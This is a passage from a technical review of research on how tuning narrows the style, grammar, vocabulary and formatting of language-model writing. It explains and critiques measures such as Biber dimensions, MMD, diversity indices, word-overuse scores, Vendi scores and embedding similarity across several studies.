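Here SE_d is the standard error of the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. A positive b_d means that the model scored lower than the human authors. They then combined the six results into one overall distance:

B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts in English. Its average shift was about as large as the shift between the two parts of the human texts. The much older davinci-002 also did well, especially on Dimension 3, where most models failed. However, it shifted significantly on Dimensions 1, 2 and 4. Both are base models, which fits Reinhart and colleagues' results for smaller Llama models. Since davinci-002 has no known tuned descendant, only the Llama pair provides direct evidence about tuning.

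Most of the models moved toward informational, explicit and non-abstract writing. The shift away from abstract writing is consistent with GPT-4o's tendency to avoid passives, which count toward the abstract end of Dimension 5. The models did well on Dimension 2, generally keeping a story as narrative as its opening.

The direction of the shift on Dimension 3 is slightly uncertain. Milička and colleagues list explicit reference as the negative pole, but it is the positive pole in Biber's loadings. If they relied on their own list, they may have the direction backwards. Their reading is still more plausible, because nominalizations and phrases joined by "and" both count toward explicit reference, and tuned models overuse both.

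Dividing by a standard error makes the scores depend on the size of the corpus. Suppose the difference between the two parts of a human text has a standard deviation of 10 points. With 500 texts, the standard error is 0.45, and a model that shifts by 5 points scores 11. With 2,000 texts, the standard error falls to 0.22, and the same shift scores 22 only because there is more evidence for it. Scores within one corpus are still comparable, because every model's shift is divided by the same number. For comparisons across corpora, it would be better to divide by the standard deviation, which gives 0.5 in both cases.

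This affects the comparison between English and Czech. The Czech corpus has 676 texts to the English corpus's 500, and the Czech version of the method has eight dimensions instead of six. These differences alone would make the overall Czech distances about a third larger, even if the models drifted equally far in both languages. The reported gap is much larger. The best Czech result, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, a distance that even the worst models in English barely exceeded. So the models probably imitated Czech less well, but with no usable base model in Czech, it is unclear whether tuning contributed.

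A more serious problem for measuring homogenization is that b_d uses only the average. A model that gave every text exactly the average human score, whether the opening came from a romance or a legal report, would get a perfect B of 0 despite having lost all its variety of register. Milička and colleagues recognize that unusually uniform continuations would count as a failure, and they plot individual texts partly for this reason, but their summary scores would not show this uniformity.

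The plots of individual texts show something like this for Llama 3.1 405B. On some texts the tuned version failed badly, and its continuations clustered at about −30 on Dimension 1 and 7.5 on Dimension 4. In Biber's data, the most informational register, official documents, averages a little below −15 on Dimension 1, and the most persuasive, professional letters, averages about 3 on Dimension 4. The clustered continuations were therefore denser and more overtly persuasive than the average for any of Biber's registers. The plot compares the tuned version with the base version, so it is fairly direct evidence that the tuned version lost variety on those texts, even though it was instructed to match the style of the opening.

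Another plot compares GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat mode with its text-continuation mode. On the first two dimensions, the differences came mostly from fiction, including humor, mystery and romance, while press and academic texts stayed roughly where they were. Milička and colleagues write that fiction, which starts at the opposite pole from the informational registers, "became even more skewed", which could mean that it moved further from those registers rather than toward them. The text-continuation mode had also been through RLHF, so it isn't a true base model.

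Instructions can change a model's average style a great deal without further training. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received ChatGPT's original long system prompt, its texts shifted substantially and fairly evenly across all genres. Its profile then resembled those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than its own profile with a short prompt. Part of what people recognize as a model's style may therefore come from the system prompt. The long prompt also required a separate instruction, placed after the opening, to continue the text, and this may have contributed to the shift. Such an even shift leaves the distances between registers mostly unchanged.

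Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature. Most models had similar average profiles at temperatures 0 and 1, although GPT-3.5 Turbo in its text-continuing mode did very well at 1 and ranked second to last at 0. Average shifts are probably still comparable across studies that used different temperatures, but spread may not be, because texts can become more varied while their average stays the same.

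### Comparing whole collections of texts

Nieth and colleagues compared whole distributions instead of averages. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), treats each text as a point with 67 coordinates, one for each of Biber's features. A function k, the kernel, gives the similarity of two texts. It is 1 when their feature counts are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

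Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two points, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Nieth and colleagues set it from the median distance between texts. If x and x′ are human texts and y and y′ are model texts, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The measure compares how similar texts are within each collection with how similar they are across the two. If people and the model write the same way, a human text resembles a model text as much as it resembles another human text, and the three terms cancel. If the model writes differently, the last term is smaller and the result is above zero.

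With this kernel, the true MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but a value above zero could come from a different average or a narrower spread. Suppose a single feature follows a bell curve in human texts, and the kernel's bandwidth, σ, equals the feature's standard deviation. A model with the same average but half the spread has an MMD² of 0.061. So does a model with the same spread but an average 0.57 standard deviations away.

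To get their human baseline, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of 600 human texts from the same register and measured the distance between them. The upper end of the 95% range was about 0.0025 in every register.

The five registers were conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. In all five, the seven tuned models exceeded the human range by so much that the human range is too small to see on the charts. Conversation was especially hard for the models, and all seven wrote conversations that were less involved on Dimension 1 than real ones, as in the invented example. Showing a model up to three human examples usually helped only slightly, although the smallest Llama model improved a lot on stories and news.

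The Qwen 3 models came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B, a fully open model, came closest in the other two registers. The Qwen result is a little surprising, because Qwen's developers trained the models partly on AI-generated text and on the outputs of larger models. Models from the same family tended to resemble one another, whatever their size, which suggests that each developer's data or methods give its models a recognizable grammar.

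### Spread within registers and between them

To measure spread alone, Nieth and colleagues standardized the 67 features so that each had a variance of 1 in human texts, then added up the variances in each model's texts. The human total is therefore about 67. The models tended to score lower in four of the five registers, which is evidence of narrowing within those registers, though Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B fell within the human range in academic writing. In conversation, the models' texts varied more than the human texts.

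The result for conversation may be weaker evidence about variety than it seems. If people almost never use a feature when they talk, its human variance is tiny, and a model that uses it occasionally can add a lot to the total. A feature that varies five times as widely in the model's texts as in human ones contributes 25 to the sum, more than a third of the human total. Pied piping, as in "the bridge over which we drove", is at least one candidate, since it is rare in speech and all seven models overused it. Comparing the variances feature by feature would show whether a few rare constructions account for the result.

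These variances also come from one text per prompt, with a different situation in each prompt, so they measure how much a model's grammar changes between situations within a register. Sixteen answers to the same prompt could be nearly identical without affecting the total.

Nieth and colleagues didn't test base models, so they can't attribute the narrowing to tuning, but they offer some indirect evidence. Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, came closer to human writing than Llama 3.3, tuned on more than 10 million, in every register except conversation. But the two models also differ in their training text, architecture and preference-tuning method, so the number of examples may not explain the result.

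Dentella and colleagues measured the distance between registers, again without a base model. They compared student essays with Wikipedia entries, first by how often 27 common words such as "the", "of" and "not" appeared. The human essays and entries differed clearly on both of the main patterns in these counts. When the prompts asked for 1,000 words and told the model to pretend to be a college student for the essays, ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable from each other on the first pattern and differed only weakly on the second. With simpler prompts, such as "Write a college argumentative essay" on a given topic, its essays and entries separated, but still by less than the human ones.

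Variation within each register fell on one pattern and rose on the other. On the first pattern, the middle half of ChatGPT's essays spanned a range of 1.23, compared with 1.62 for the students' essays. On the second, the ranges were 2.07 for ChatGPT and 1.63 for the students. The Wikipedia entries showed the same reversal. These ranges are rough because each group had only 50 texts, but they suggest that a model can make two registers more alike while its texts within each register remain quite varied.

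The most relevant evidence on tuning comes from fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave story openings to the base 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and to its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a website where anyone can publish. Li and colleagues used style embeddings instead of counting grammatical features. These embeddings come from a neural network trained to represent how a text is written and to ignore what it is about.

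Style varied less across stories as training went on. The difference in style between the three sources also shrank, and by the final checkpoint it was more than 90% smaller than in the human stories. The finished model continued stories from *The New Yorker* and from the public website in much the same style, which was closer to that of the amateur stories than the literary ones.

The 90% figure compares human writing with the final model, so it includes any diversity the base model had already lost. The prompt also changed between the base model and SFT, from the story alone to an instruction in a chat template. The SFT and later checkpoints all received the same kind of prompt, so a difference in prompting does not explain the further narrowing after SFT. The embeddings can't show which parts of the grammar became more uniform. Counting Biber's features in the same continuations would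 show this and, at least for fiction, provide the base-model comparison that Nieth and colleagues lack.

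## Measuring sentence structure, vocabulary and formatting

Biber's dimensions measure where a text falls on each stylistic scale, but not how many different sentence structures or words a model uses. To measure this variety, researchers sort every item in a collection of texts into kinds, such as types of phrase, and calculate how the items are distributed. Comparing similar counts from before and after tuning shows which words and formatting habits become more common.

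### Two indices of diversity

Ecologists have two standard indices for how varied the species in a habitat are, and linguists can apply both to sentence constructions. If pᵢ is the share of sentences that use construction i, then

Shannon index: H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Simpson index: D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The Shannon index measures how unpredictable the next sentence's construction is. The Simpson index is the chance that two sentences drawn at random have different constructions. Both are 0 if every sentence has the same construction, and rise as a text uses more constructions or uses them more evenly.

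Suppose a base model and its tuned version each write 100 sentences, and a researcher sorts them into four constructions. The last column shows what would happen if the tuned model also dropped its two rarest constructions.

| Construction | Base model | Tuned model | Tuned model without rare constructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Statement with a subordinate clause | 30 | 28 | 30 |
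| Quotation with "said" | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Fragment | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Shannon index** | 1.28 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| **Simpson index** | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

For the base model, the Simpson index is 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.70, and the Shannon index is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28. Raising e to the power of the Shannon index gives the effective number of constructions, which is how many equally common constructions would produce the same index. It falls from 3.6 for the base model to 2.0 for the tuned model.

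Losing the two rare constructions lowers the Shannon index by an eighth but the Simpson index by less than 3%. The Shannon index is therefore the better first check for researchers worried about rare constructions disappearing. Both values also depend on how finely researchers divide the constructions, so they are comparable only between texts sorted by the same scheme.

### Why longer texts look less varied

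The oldest measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. A "token" here is a whole word, not a piece of one as in a language model. The first sentence of the newspaper report about the bridge has 17 words, 16 of them different, which gives a ratio of 0.94. With the second sentence added, there are 22 words, 20 of them different, so the ratio falls to 0.91, although the writing has not become more repetitive. Over thousands of words the ratio falls much further, because words such as "the" and "a" keep recurring while new words become rarer.

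Tuned and base models often write answers of different lengths, so comparing their raw ratios can be misleading. The usual fix is to calculate the ratio on samples of the same size.

Counts of shared grammar also depend on how many different grammatical rules a reply contains, since a reply with more rules has more chances to match. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models that replied to people in everyday dialogues. The odds of sharing grammatical rules with the person's last remark were 56% higher for the tuned models than for the base models. When the number of different rules in the reply was held constant, the odds were 40% lower for the tuned models.

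### News leads from two generations of models

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) applied both indices to the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles. The researchers gave each model a headline and the first three words of the real paragraph, and the model wrote the rest. The older group had six base models available by 2023, from the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families. The newer group had six tuned models, including three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

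They then used a program to parse each sentence, or work out its grammatical structure, with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed set of rules that linguists have developed over decades. The program identifies the construction behind every phrase and assigns every word a "lexical type", which is a very fine grammatical class, such as a verb that takes a noun phrase as its object. The types also cover punctuation marks. Gude and colleagues' "lexical diversity" therefore measures the variety of grammatical roles that words play, rather than the variety of vocabulary.

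The journalists' paragraphs had the most varied constructions, followed by those of the base models and then the tuned models. For lexical types, the base models scored highest, followed by the journalists, and the tuned models scored much lower. Human news from late 2023 and early 2025 had nearly the same diversity, so a change in news writing does not explain the gap between the base and tuned models.

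The tuned models used more adjectives, common nouns and transitive verbs than the base models, and fewer names, dates and measurements. The base models used "I", "you" and "we" more, often inside quotations. The tuned models' paragraphs also had much less varied punctuation, which accounts for part of the drop in lexical types.

The narrowing shows most clearly in sentence length. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 words or fewer, as did 35% to 39% of the base models', compared with 1% to 4% of the tuned models'.

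The model generation, the prompt and the tuning all changed at once. The base models continued the text, while the tuned models were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences, without a title or bullets. That instruction may well discourage fragments and very short sentences. The newer models also had different training data, and most were larger. The two Mistral 7B models are the closest to a matched pair. The share of short sentences fell from 38% in the base model to 4% in the tuned one, but the tuned model is a later version and had the new prompt. The study is good evidence that the newer assistants wrote more uniform news leads under these conditions, but it does not show how much of the change came from tuning. Running Qwen 2.5's public base models on the same headlines would help separate the effect of tuning.

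### Stories, where vocabulary became more varied

Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) got a partly opposite result in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, which compared the base and tuned versions of six models, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, Falcon and OLMo families. Each model wrote one continuation for each of 10,000 story prompts by Reddit users, and the researchers measured variety across the whole pool of continuations.

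The vocabulary score was the average share of distinct items among single words, word pairs and word triples. Each calculation used a sample of 40,000 items, so that longer stories would not score lower. For sentence structure, each sentence was represented as a tree of grammatical relations between its words, and the score was the average distance between trees. A third score used embeddings to compare meaning.

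Tuning made vocabulary more varied and brought it closer to the human level, with tuned models scoring between 52 and 57 compared with 59 for the human stories. It also made sentence structure and meaning less varied. The fall was larger for structure, which moved further from the human level. In OLMo, the only model with a checkpoint between the stages, SFT changed little, while DPO accounted for both the richer vocabulary and the narrower structure.

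Guo and colleagues also checked how much of the human range of sentence structures the tuned models covered. Over 99% of the models' sentences resembled structures in the human stories, but only 35% of the human sentences resembled something Llama wrote, and only 75% resembled something Qwen wrote. The models wrote normal English but used a narrower range of structures. Asking for a story "as creative as possible" made almost no difference to any of the three scores.

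### Why the studies disagree about vocabulary

The two studies agree that tuned models use less varied sentence structures. They disagree about "lexical diversity" partly because they count different things. In the invented text "Critics condemned proposals. Residents welcomed investments. Officials praised volunteers," all nine words are different, so the type-token ratio is 1. But grammatically the text contains only plural nouns and transitive verbs, so its variety of lexical types is very low. A tuned model that wrote like this would score high on Guo and colleagues' measure and low on Gude and colleagues' measure.

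The prompts also differ in how freely the model can invent details. A story can be entirely made up, but a news lead soon needs real names, dates and quotations, which a cautious assistant may avoid because it has no source for them.

Repetitive base-model output could also produce the conflict. Base models sometimes write the same sentence repeatedly, as davinci-002 did at temperature 0. Each repeat adds words but no new ones, so a few repetitive stories can lower the base model's vocabulary score and make tuning appear to enrich vocabulary. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, low enough to risk this. Gude and colleagues used 0.7 and a small penalty for repeating words. Counting the repeated sentences in the base models' stories would show how much repetition affects the scores.

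Vocabulary can also become richer while the answers to one prompt become more alike. Both studies pooled texts from different prompts, so neither measured variety among answers to the same prompt. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) measured this in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* by having three matched pairs of models explain their answers to multiple-choice questions, five times per question. They calculated the share of distinct word pairs and a score based on Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the other answers to the same question.

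The share of different word pairs rose in some cases and fell in others, while variety across the five explanations fell in all nine combinations of model and test. For Mistral 7B on common-sense questions, the share of different word pairs rose from 0.72 to 0.75, while variety across explanations fell from 0.83 to 0.75. The two measures still differed in this way when Proskurina and colleagues kept only questions where both versions chose the same answer and cut the explanations to equal length, so longer answers do not explain the difference. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports a difference in the same direction for replies to Reddit conversations. In every pair, the base model's repeated continuations overlapped less in wording.

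A tuned model's outputs can become more homogeneous even as their vocabulary becomes more varied, because the model may use a wide vocabulary in much the same way each time.

### Tracing overused words to tuning

An index of diversity does not show which words became more common. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that "delves", the best-known example, rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words of scientific abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Scientists' use of chatbots probably caused the rise, but the rise doesn't show whether tuning made chatbots overuse the word. Comparing a tuned model with human writers doesn't show this either, because the base model may already have overused it. Attributing a word's overuse to tuning requires comparing texts from people, the base model and the tuned model.

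Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and compared the models' continuations with the real second halves. The tuned model used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, against 4 for the base model. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human writers did.

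Some of the percentages are less reliable than they look. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but its base rate was 0.6 per million, which is only one or two occurrences in a collection of this size. "Radar" is also on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the tuned model stayed on that topic.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and length, one with many of the overused words and the other with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favored the version with more of the words. If developers' raters have the same slight preference, training on very large numbers of comparisons could make a model use these words much more often.

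The statistical support for that preference is weaker than reported. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which again gives an estimate of 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. They report this as highly significant, but their test compares the estimate with zero. The estimate is only 1.5 standard errors from 50%, the rate expected if raters chose at random. The experiment is therefore consistent with the idea that raters reward these words, but does not establish it.

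#### The Triangulated Preference Shift score

Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, turned the three-way comparison into a single score that needs no hand-picked word list. They used 42,000 medical abstracts from before ChatGPT and six pairs of base and tuned models. For each word they estimated how often a 50-word stretch of text contains it at least once. Counting presence instead of occurrences stops one abstract about radar from distorting the result. If H, B and T are the rates for the human, base and tuned texts, the score is

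min(T − H, T − B) − max(0, B − H)

The first part of the score is how much more often the tuned model uses a word than people do, or than the base model does, whichever difference is smaller. It is positive only if the tuned model uses the word more than both. The second part subtracts any overuse, relative to people, that the base model already had. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, give the example of a word that appears in 10% of human stretches of text, 12% of base-model stretches and 20% of tuned-model stretches. The score is min(10, 8) − 2, or 6 percentage points. If the word appeared in 18% of base-model stretches instead, the score would be min(10, 2) − 8, or −6 percentage points.

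In the first example, tuning raised the word's rate by 8 points, but the formula gives 6. The formula measures the rise from the base model's rate, which already excludes the base model's overuse, and then subtracts that overuse again. The score is therefore a cautious way to find words that tuning made more common, but it does not estimate the size of the increase.

The top-ranked words are ordinary ones, including "to", "these", "this", "furthermore", "such" and "additionally". "Highlight" and "crucial" rank a little lower. "Delve" can't rank high because the score is a difference between rates, and even a greatly overused rare word appears in few texts.

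Juzek and colleagues found that over all words, the tuned version was closer to human writers than the base version in five of the six families, all but Llama. For nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, that advantage shrank or reversed. Readers probably notice the words that got worse but miss the improvement in words like "the" and "of".

Ming and colleagues also looked up where the words came from. English has many pairs such as "help" and "assist", where the plainer word is Germanic and the more formal one came through French or Latin. In most model families and word classes, the tuned models used a larger share of these Romance words than the base models did. Llama was again an exception, because although its nouns and adverbs became more Romance, it used fewer of both, and its overall Romance share fell. Ming and colleagues tentatively suggest that tuning favors a language of prestige.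 The pattern would also fit the shift toward dense, noun-heavy prose that Biber's features show.

Despite its name, the score can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge, because the tuned models had also been through SFT. Overuse of a word also shows that a model's vocabulary has shifted, but not necessarily that it has narrowed. For example, a model that starts to use "nuanced" occasionally has, if anything, a slightly larger vocabulary.

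### Four pairs with no significant difference

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that tuning is not the source of the AI style. The study counts 24 features, including semicolons, bullet points, "delve into" and "in conclusion", in 1,000 texts from each model. It divides the model's rate for each feature by the rate in a large sample of pretraining text, so a ratio of 1 means normal use, and then averages the ratios. The base and tuned versions did not differ significantly in any of the four pairs.

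| Pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. A p-value of 0.26 means that the data are too noisy to rule out chance, not that the two versions are the same. To show that they are the same, a researcher would have to choose a difference small enough to ignore and show that the confidence interval contains only smaller differences. If the four pairs count as four observations, the typical change is roughly a threefold rise, with a 95% interval from a halving to a 17-fold increase. That interval is wide enough to include a decrease, no change, or a large increase.

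Much of the noise comes from averaging ratios when some features are extremely rare in the reference text. The tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,097 times as often as its reference, and this one feature accounts for over four-fifths of its average. The reference was Dolma, OLMo's pretraining data, in which the study found almost no headings. The other model families were compared with the Pile, an older collection in which headings were about 800 times as common. Against the Pile, OLMo's ratio for headings would have been about 2.6. The only fall in the table also depends heavily on one feature, since "delve into" accounts for some 60% of the average for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would stop single features from dominating.

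The Mistral models are not a true pair either, because the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned one is version 0.2. The 1,000 texts per model came from only 15 prompts, all of which asked for essays on subjects such as remote work.

Mahapatra has a good point about those essays. Pretraining text includes fiction, forum posts and computer code, while people mostly ask assistants for explanations, which contain more headings and lists whoever writes them. Some of the apparent overuse therefore comes from comparing essays with everything else. This is a reason to compare models with human texts of the same kind, but it doesn't show that tuning has no effect.

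### Headings, lists and em dashes

Models usually produce headings, bold text and lists in markdown, a notation in which a # marks a heading and asterisks mark bold type. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted these features and em dashes in essays of about 1,000 words by twelve tuned models from five developers. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by humans averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so a high rate alone is poor evidence that a machine wrote a text.

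Asking for plain prose without markdown removed nearly all the formatting from every model's output, but the effect on em dashes varied much more between models. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell to 0.2 per 1,000 words, while GPT-4.1's fell only to 9.1. In a further test that explicitly banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words. The task matters too, since GPT-4o used em dashes fairly often in these essays but very rarely in Gude and colleagues' news leads.

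Freeburg proposes that models learn to use dashes from markdown-heavy training text, and that each developer's tuning then strengthens or weakens the tendency. The only direct comparison was between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, where em dashes fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words to zero. This is slim evidence, because the count fell only from four to zero in ten essays. Freeburg did not test base versions of the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, and infers that tuning increased their dash use only from the finished models' high rates.

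There is some direct evidence that whether tuning increases or decreases the use of headings and lists depends on the developer. Markdown features in the Llama essays fell from 28 in the base version to 5 in the tuned one. In Mahapatra's data, the tuned OLMo model used headings at least 21 times as often as its base version. The two comparisons used different prompts, and both models are small. Still, a developer can apparently tune formatting up or down, so a change in one model family's formatting is weak evidence about the general effect of preference tuning.

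## Measuring how similar repeated answers are in meaning

Counts of words and constructions can't show whether two answers express the same idea. "Time is a river that carries us all" and "The hours flow past like water" have no words in common, but both compare time to flowing water. "Time is a thief that robs us all" shares six of its eight words with the first sentence but makes a different comparison. To compare meanings across thousands of answers, researchers mostly use embeddings. *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known paper to claim that different models now give the same answers, also bases that claim on embeddings.

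### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model represents each text as a list of numbers, which works like an arrow from the origin to a point. The angle between two arrows shows how closely the texts are related in meaning. Researchers usually report the cosine of that angle:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of arrow a. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, with (0.8, 0.6) for the river metaphor and (0.6, 0.8) for the flowing hours. Both arrows have length 1, so the cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A text at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0 against the river metaphor, because the two arrows are at right angles.

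The scale of similarity scores depends on the embedding model. For the same answers, Schaeffer and colleagues got an average similarity of 0.805 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 0.831 with Google's EmbeddingGemma. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how that model scores texts that clearly differ.

Embeddings reflect topic, wording and layout as well as ideas. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier test by Tevet and Berant in which measures of this kind were worse than human judges at recognizing variety in human writing.

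### Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score

The simplest summary of a set of answers is the mean pairwise distance, which is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. If three of four answers are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them, three of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and three have a distance of 1, for a mean of 0.5.

Four answers with a cosine similarity of 0.5 for every pair also have a mean distance of 0.5. A set with one odd answer can therefore have the same mean distance as a set in which every answer is somewhat different.

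Friedman and Dieng proposed a measure that can, in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It extends the effective number based on the Shannon index to cases where nobody has sorted the items into kinds. The researcher puts the similarities of all n answers into a table K with n rows and n columns, divides every entry by n, and finds the eigenvalues of the result. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the similarity in the table divides among independent directions. If λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue, then

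Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For the four answers with one odd one out, the table divided by 4 is

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

When answers within each group are identical and answers in different groups are unrelated, the nonzero eigenvalues are each group's share of the answers, here 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy is 0.216 + 0.347 ≈ 0.562, and raising e to that power gives a Vendi score of about 1.75, slightly below the score for two fully distinct answers. The four moderately different answers have one eigenvalue of 0.625 and three of 0.125, which give a Vendi score of about 2.9.

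The score ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to the number of answers, when they are all completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). Sixteen answers can't score above 16, so a comparison between a base and a tuned model needs the same number of answers from each.

Neither measure accounts for quality, and this can favor base models. Shypula and colleagues prompted three models from the Llama 3.1 family to write programs for open-ended tasks, then ran the programs. The base model's programs were the most diverse by cosine distance, but very few of them worked, and broken programs can differ from one another in many ways.

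### Judging whether answers contradict each other

Embeddings often place "The bridge is safe to cross" close to its opposite, "The bridge is not safe to cross", because the two share a subject and nearly all their words. Another method uses a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

A common scoring rule gives each pair of answers +1 if they contradict each other, 0 if they are neutral and −1 if one implies the other. Suppose four people say whether a bridge is safe. Two say yes, one says no and one says to ask the council. The two yeses imply each other, which scores −1. Each yes contradicts the no, which adds 2 in total. The three pairs that include the council answer are neutral, so the average over all six pairs is 1/6. The model that labels the pairs can also group answers that imply one another,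 and some methods use these groups to estimate a language model's uncertainty.

Measuring contradiction suits questions of fact and opinion better than creative writing. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time don't contradict each other, and neither do a ghost story and a love story. A model could therefore score close to 0 whether it wrote sixteen very different stories or sixteen with the same plot but different names and details. Summaries of one text can also emphasize different things without contradicting each other, which may partly explain why Kirk and colleagues' contradiction measure showed no real change after RLHF, although their other measures did.

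### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 real user prompts that each have many possible good answers. They took short, harmless English requests to GPT-4 models from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and used GPT-4o to pick out the open-ended ones. Examples include "Name one meaning of life" and "Write a May the 4th joke". Over half of the prompts ask for creative writing.

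In a selection of the prompts, a majority of the three annotators judged 89% to be open-ended. They thought that about a fifth had fewer than three reasonable answers, so some repetition is unavoidable.

For the main test, Jiang and colleagues took 100 of the prompts and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They compared the answers using text-embedding-3-small. The headline results cover 25 of the models.

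When one model answered a prompt 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Over the full list of models, the figure was 70%. It tended to rise with model size. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a figure of 24%, compared with 74% for the one with 72 billion. Small models' answers may contain more ideas, but they may also stray off topic more often, and the study did not measure quality.

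Rewording the prompt made answers only slightly less similar. On 30 prompts with four paraphrases each, answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to different wordings. Answers were also only slightly less similar when a prompt had many reasonable answers. Average similarity was 0.80 for prompts that at least one annotator thought had over 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

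Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This let them raise the temperature to 2 without getting nonsense. Even so, 81% of pairs of answers had a similarity score above 0.7, and 61% scored above 0.8.

Similarity **between models** was lower but still high. GPT-4o's answers had an average similarity of 0.88 with one another, 0.81 with DeepSeek-V3's and 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would come from one model if every model had its own way of answering.

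The study's main example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described two groups, a large one centered on "time is a river" and a smaller one centered on "time is a weaver".

### One dominant metaphor instead of two

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this example in September 2026. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also analyzed 2,150 answers from 43 models in the original study, shared by Jiang and colleagues.

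A two-dimensional plot represents these answers poorly because two dimensions capture only 18% to 19% of the variation in the original embeddings. Three clustering methods, which group nearby points automatically, found between 4 and 44 groups in the full set, but these counts depend on the settings and the sample. With coarser settings, two of the methods found exactly two groups. On samples of 750 original answers, the same two methods found only one to three.

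Reading the answers gives stronger evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record everything that each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. In the original set, the next most common comparison was a thief, at 4.5%, and weaving appeared in 3.3%. A second reader, also a language model, labeled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels. Its labels for whether a river appeared matched the first reader's for all 100 new answers and 98 of the original ones.

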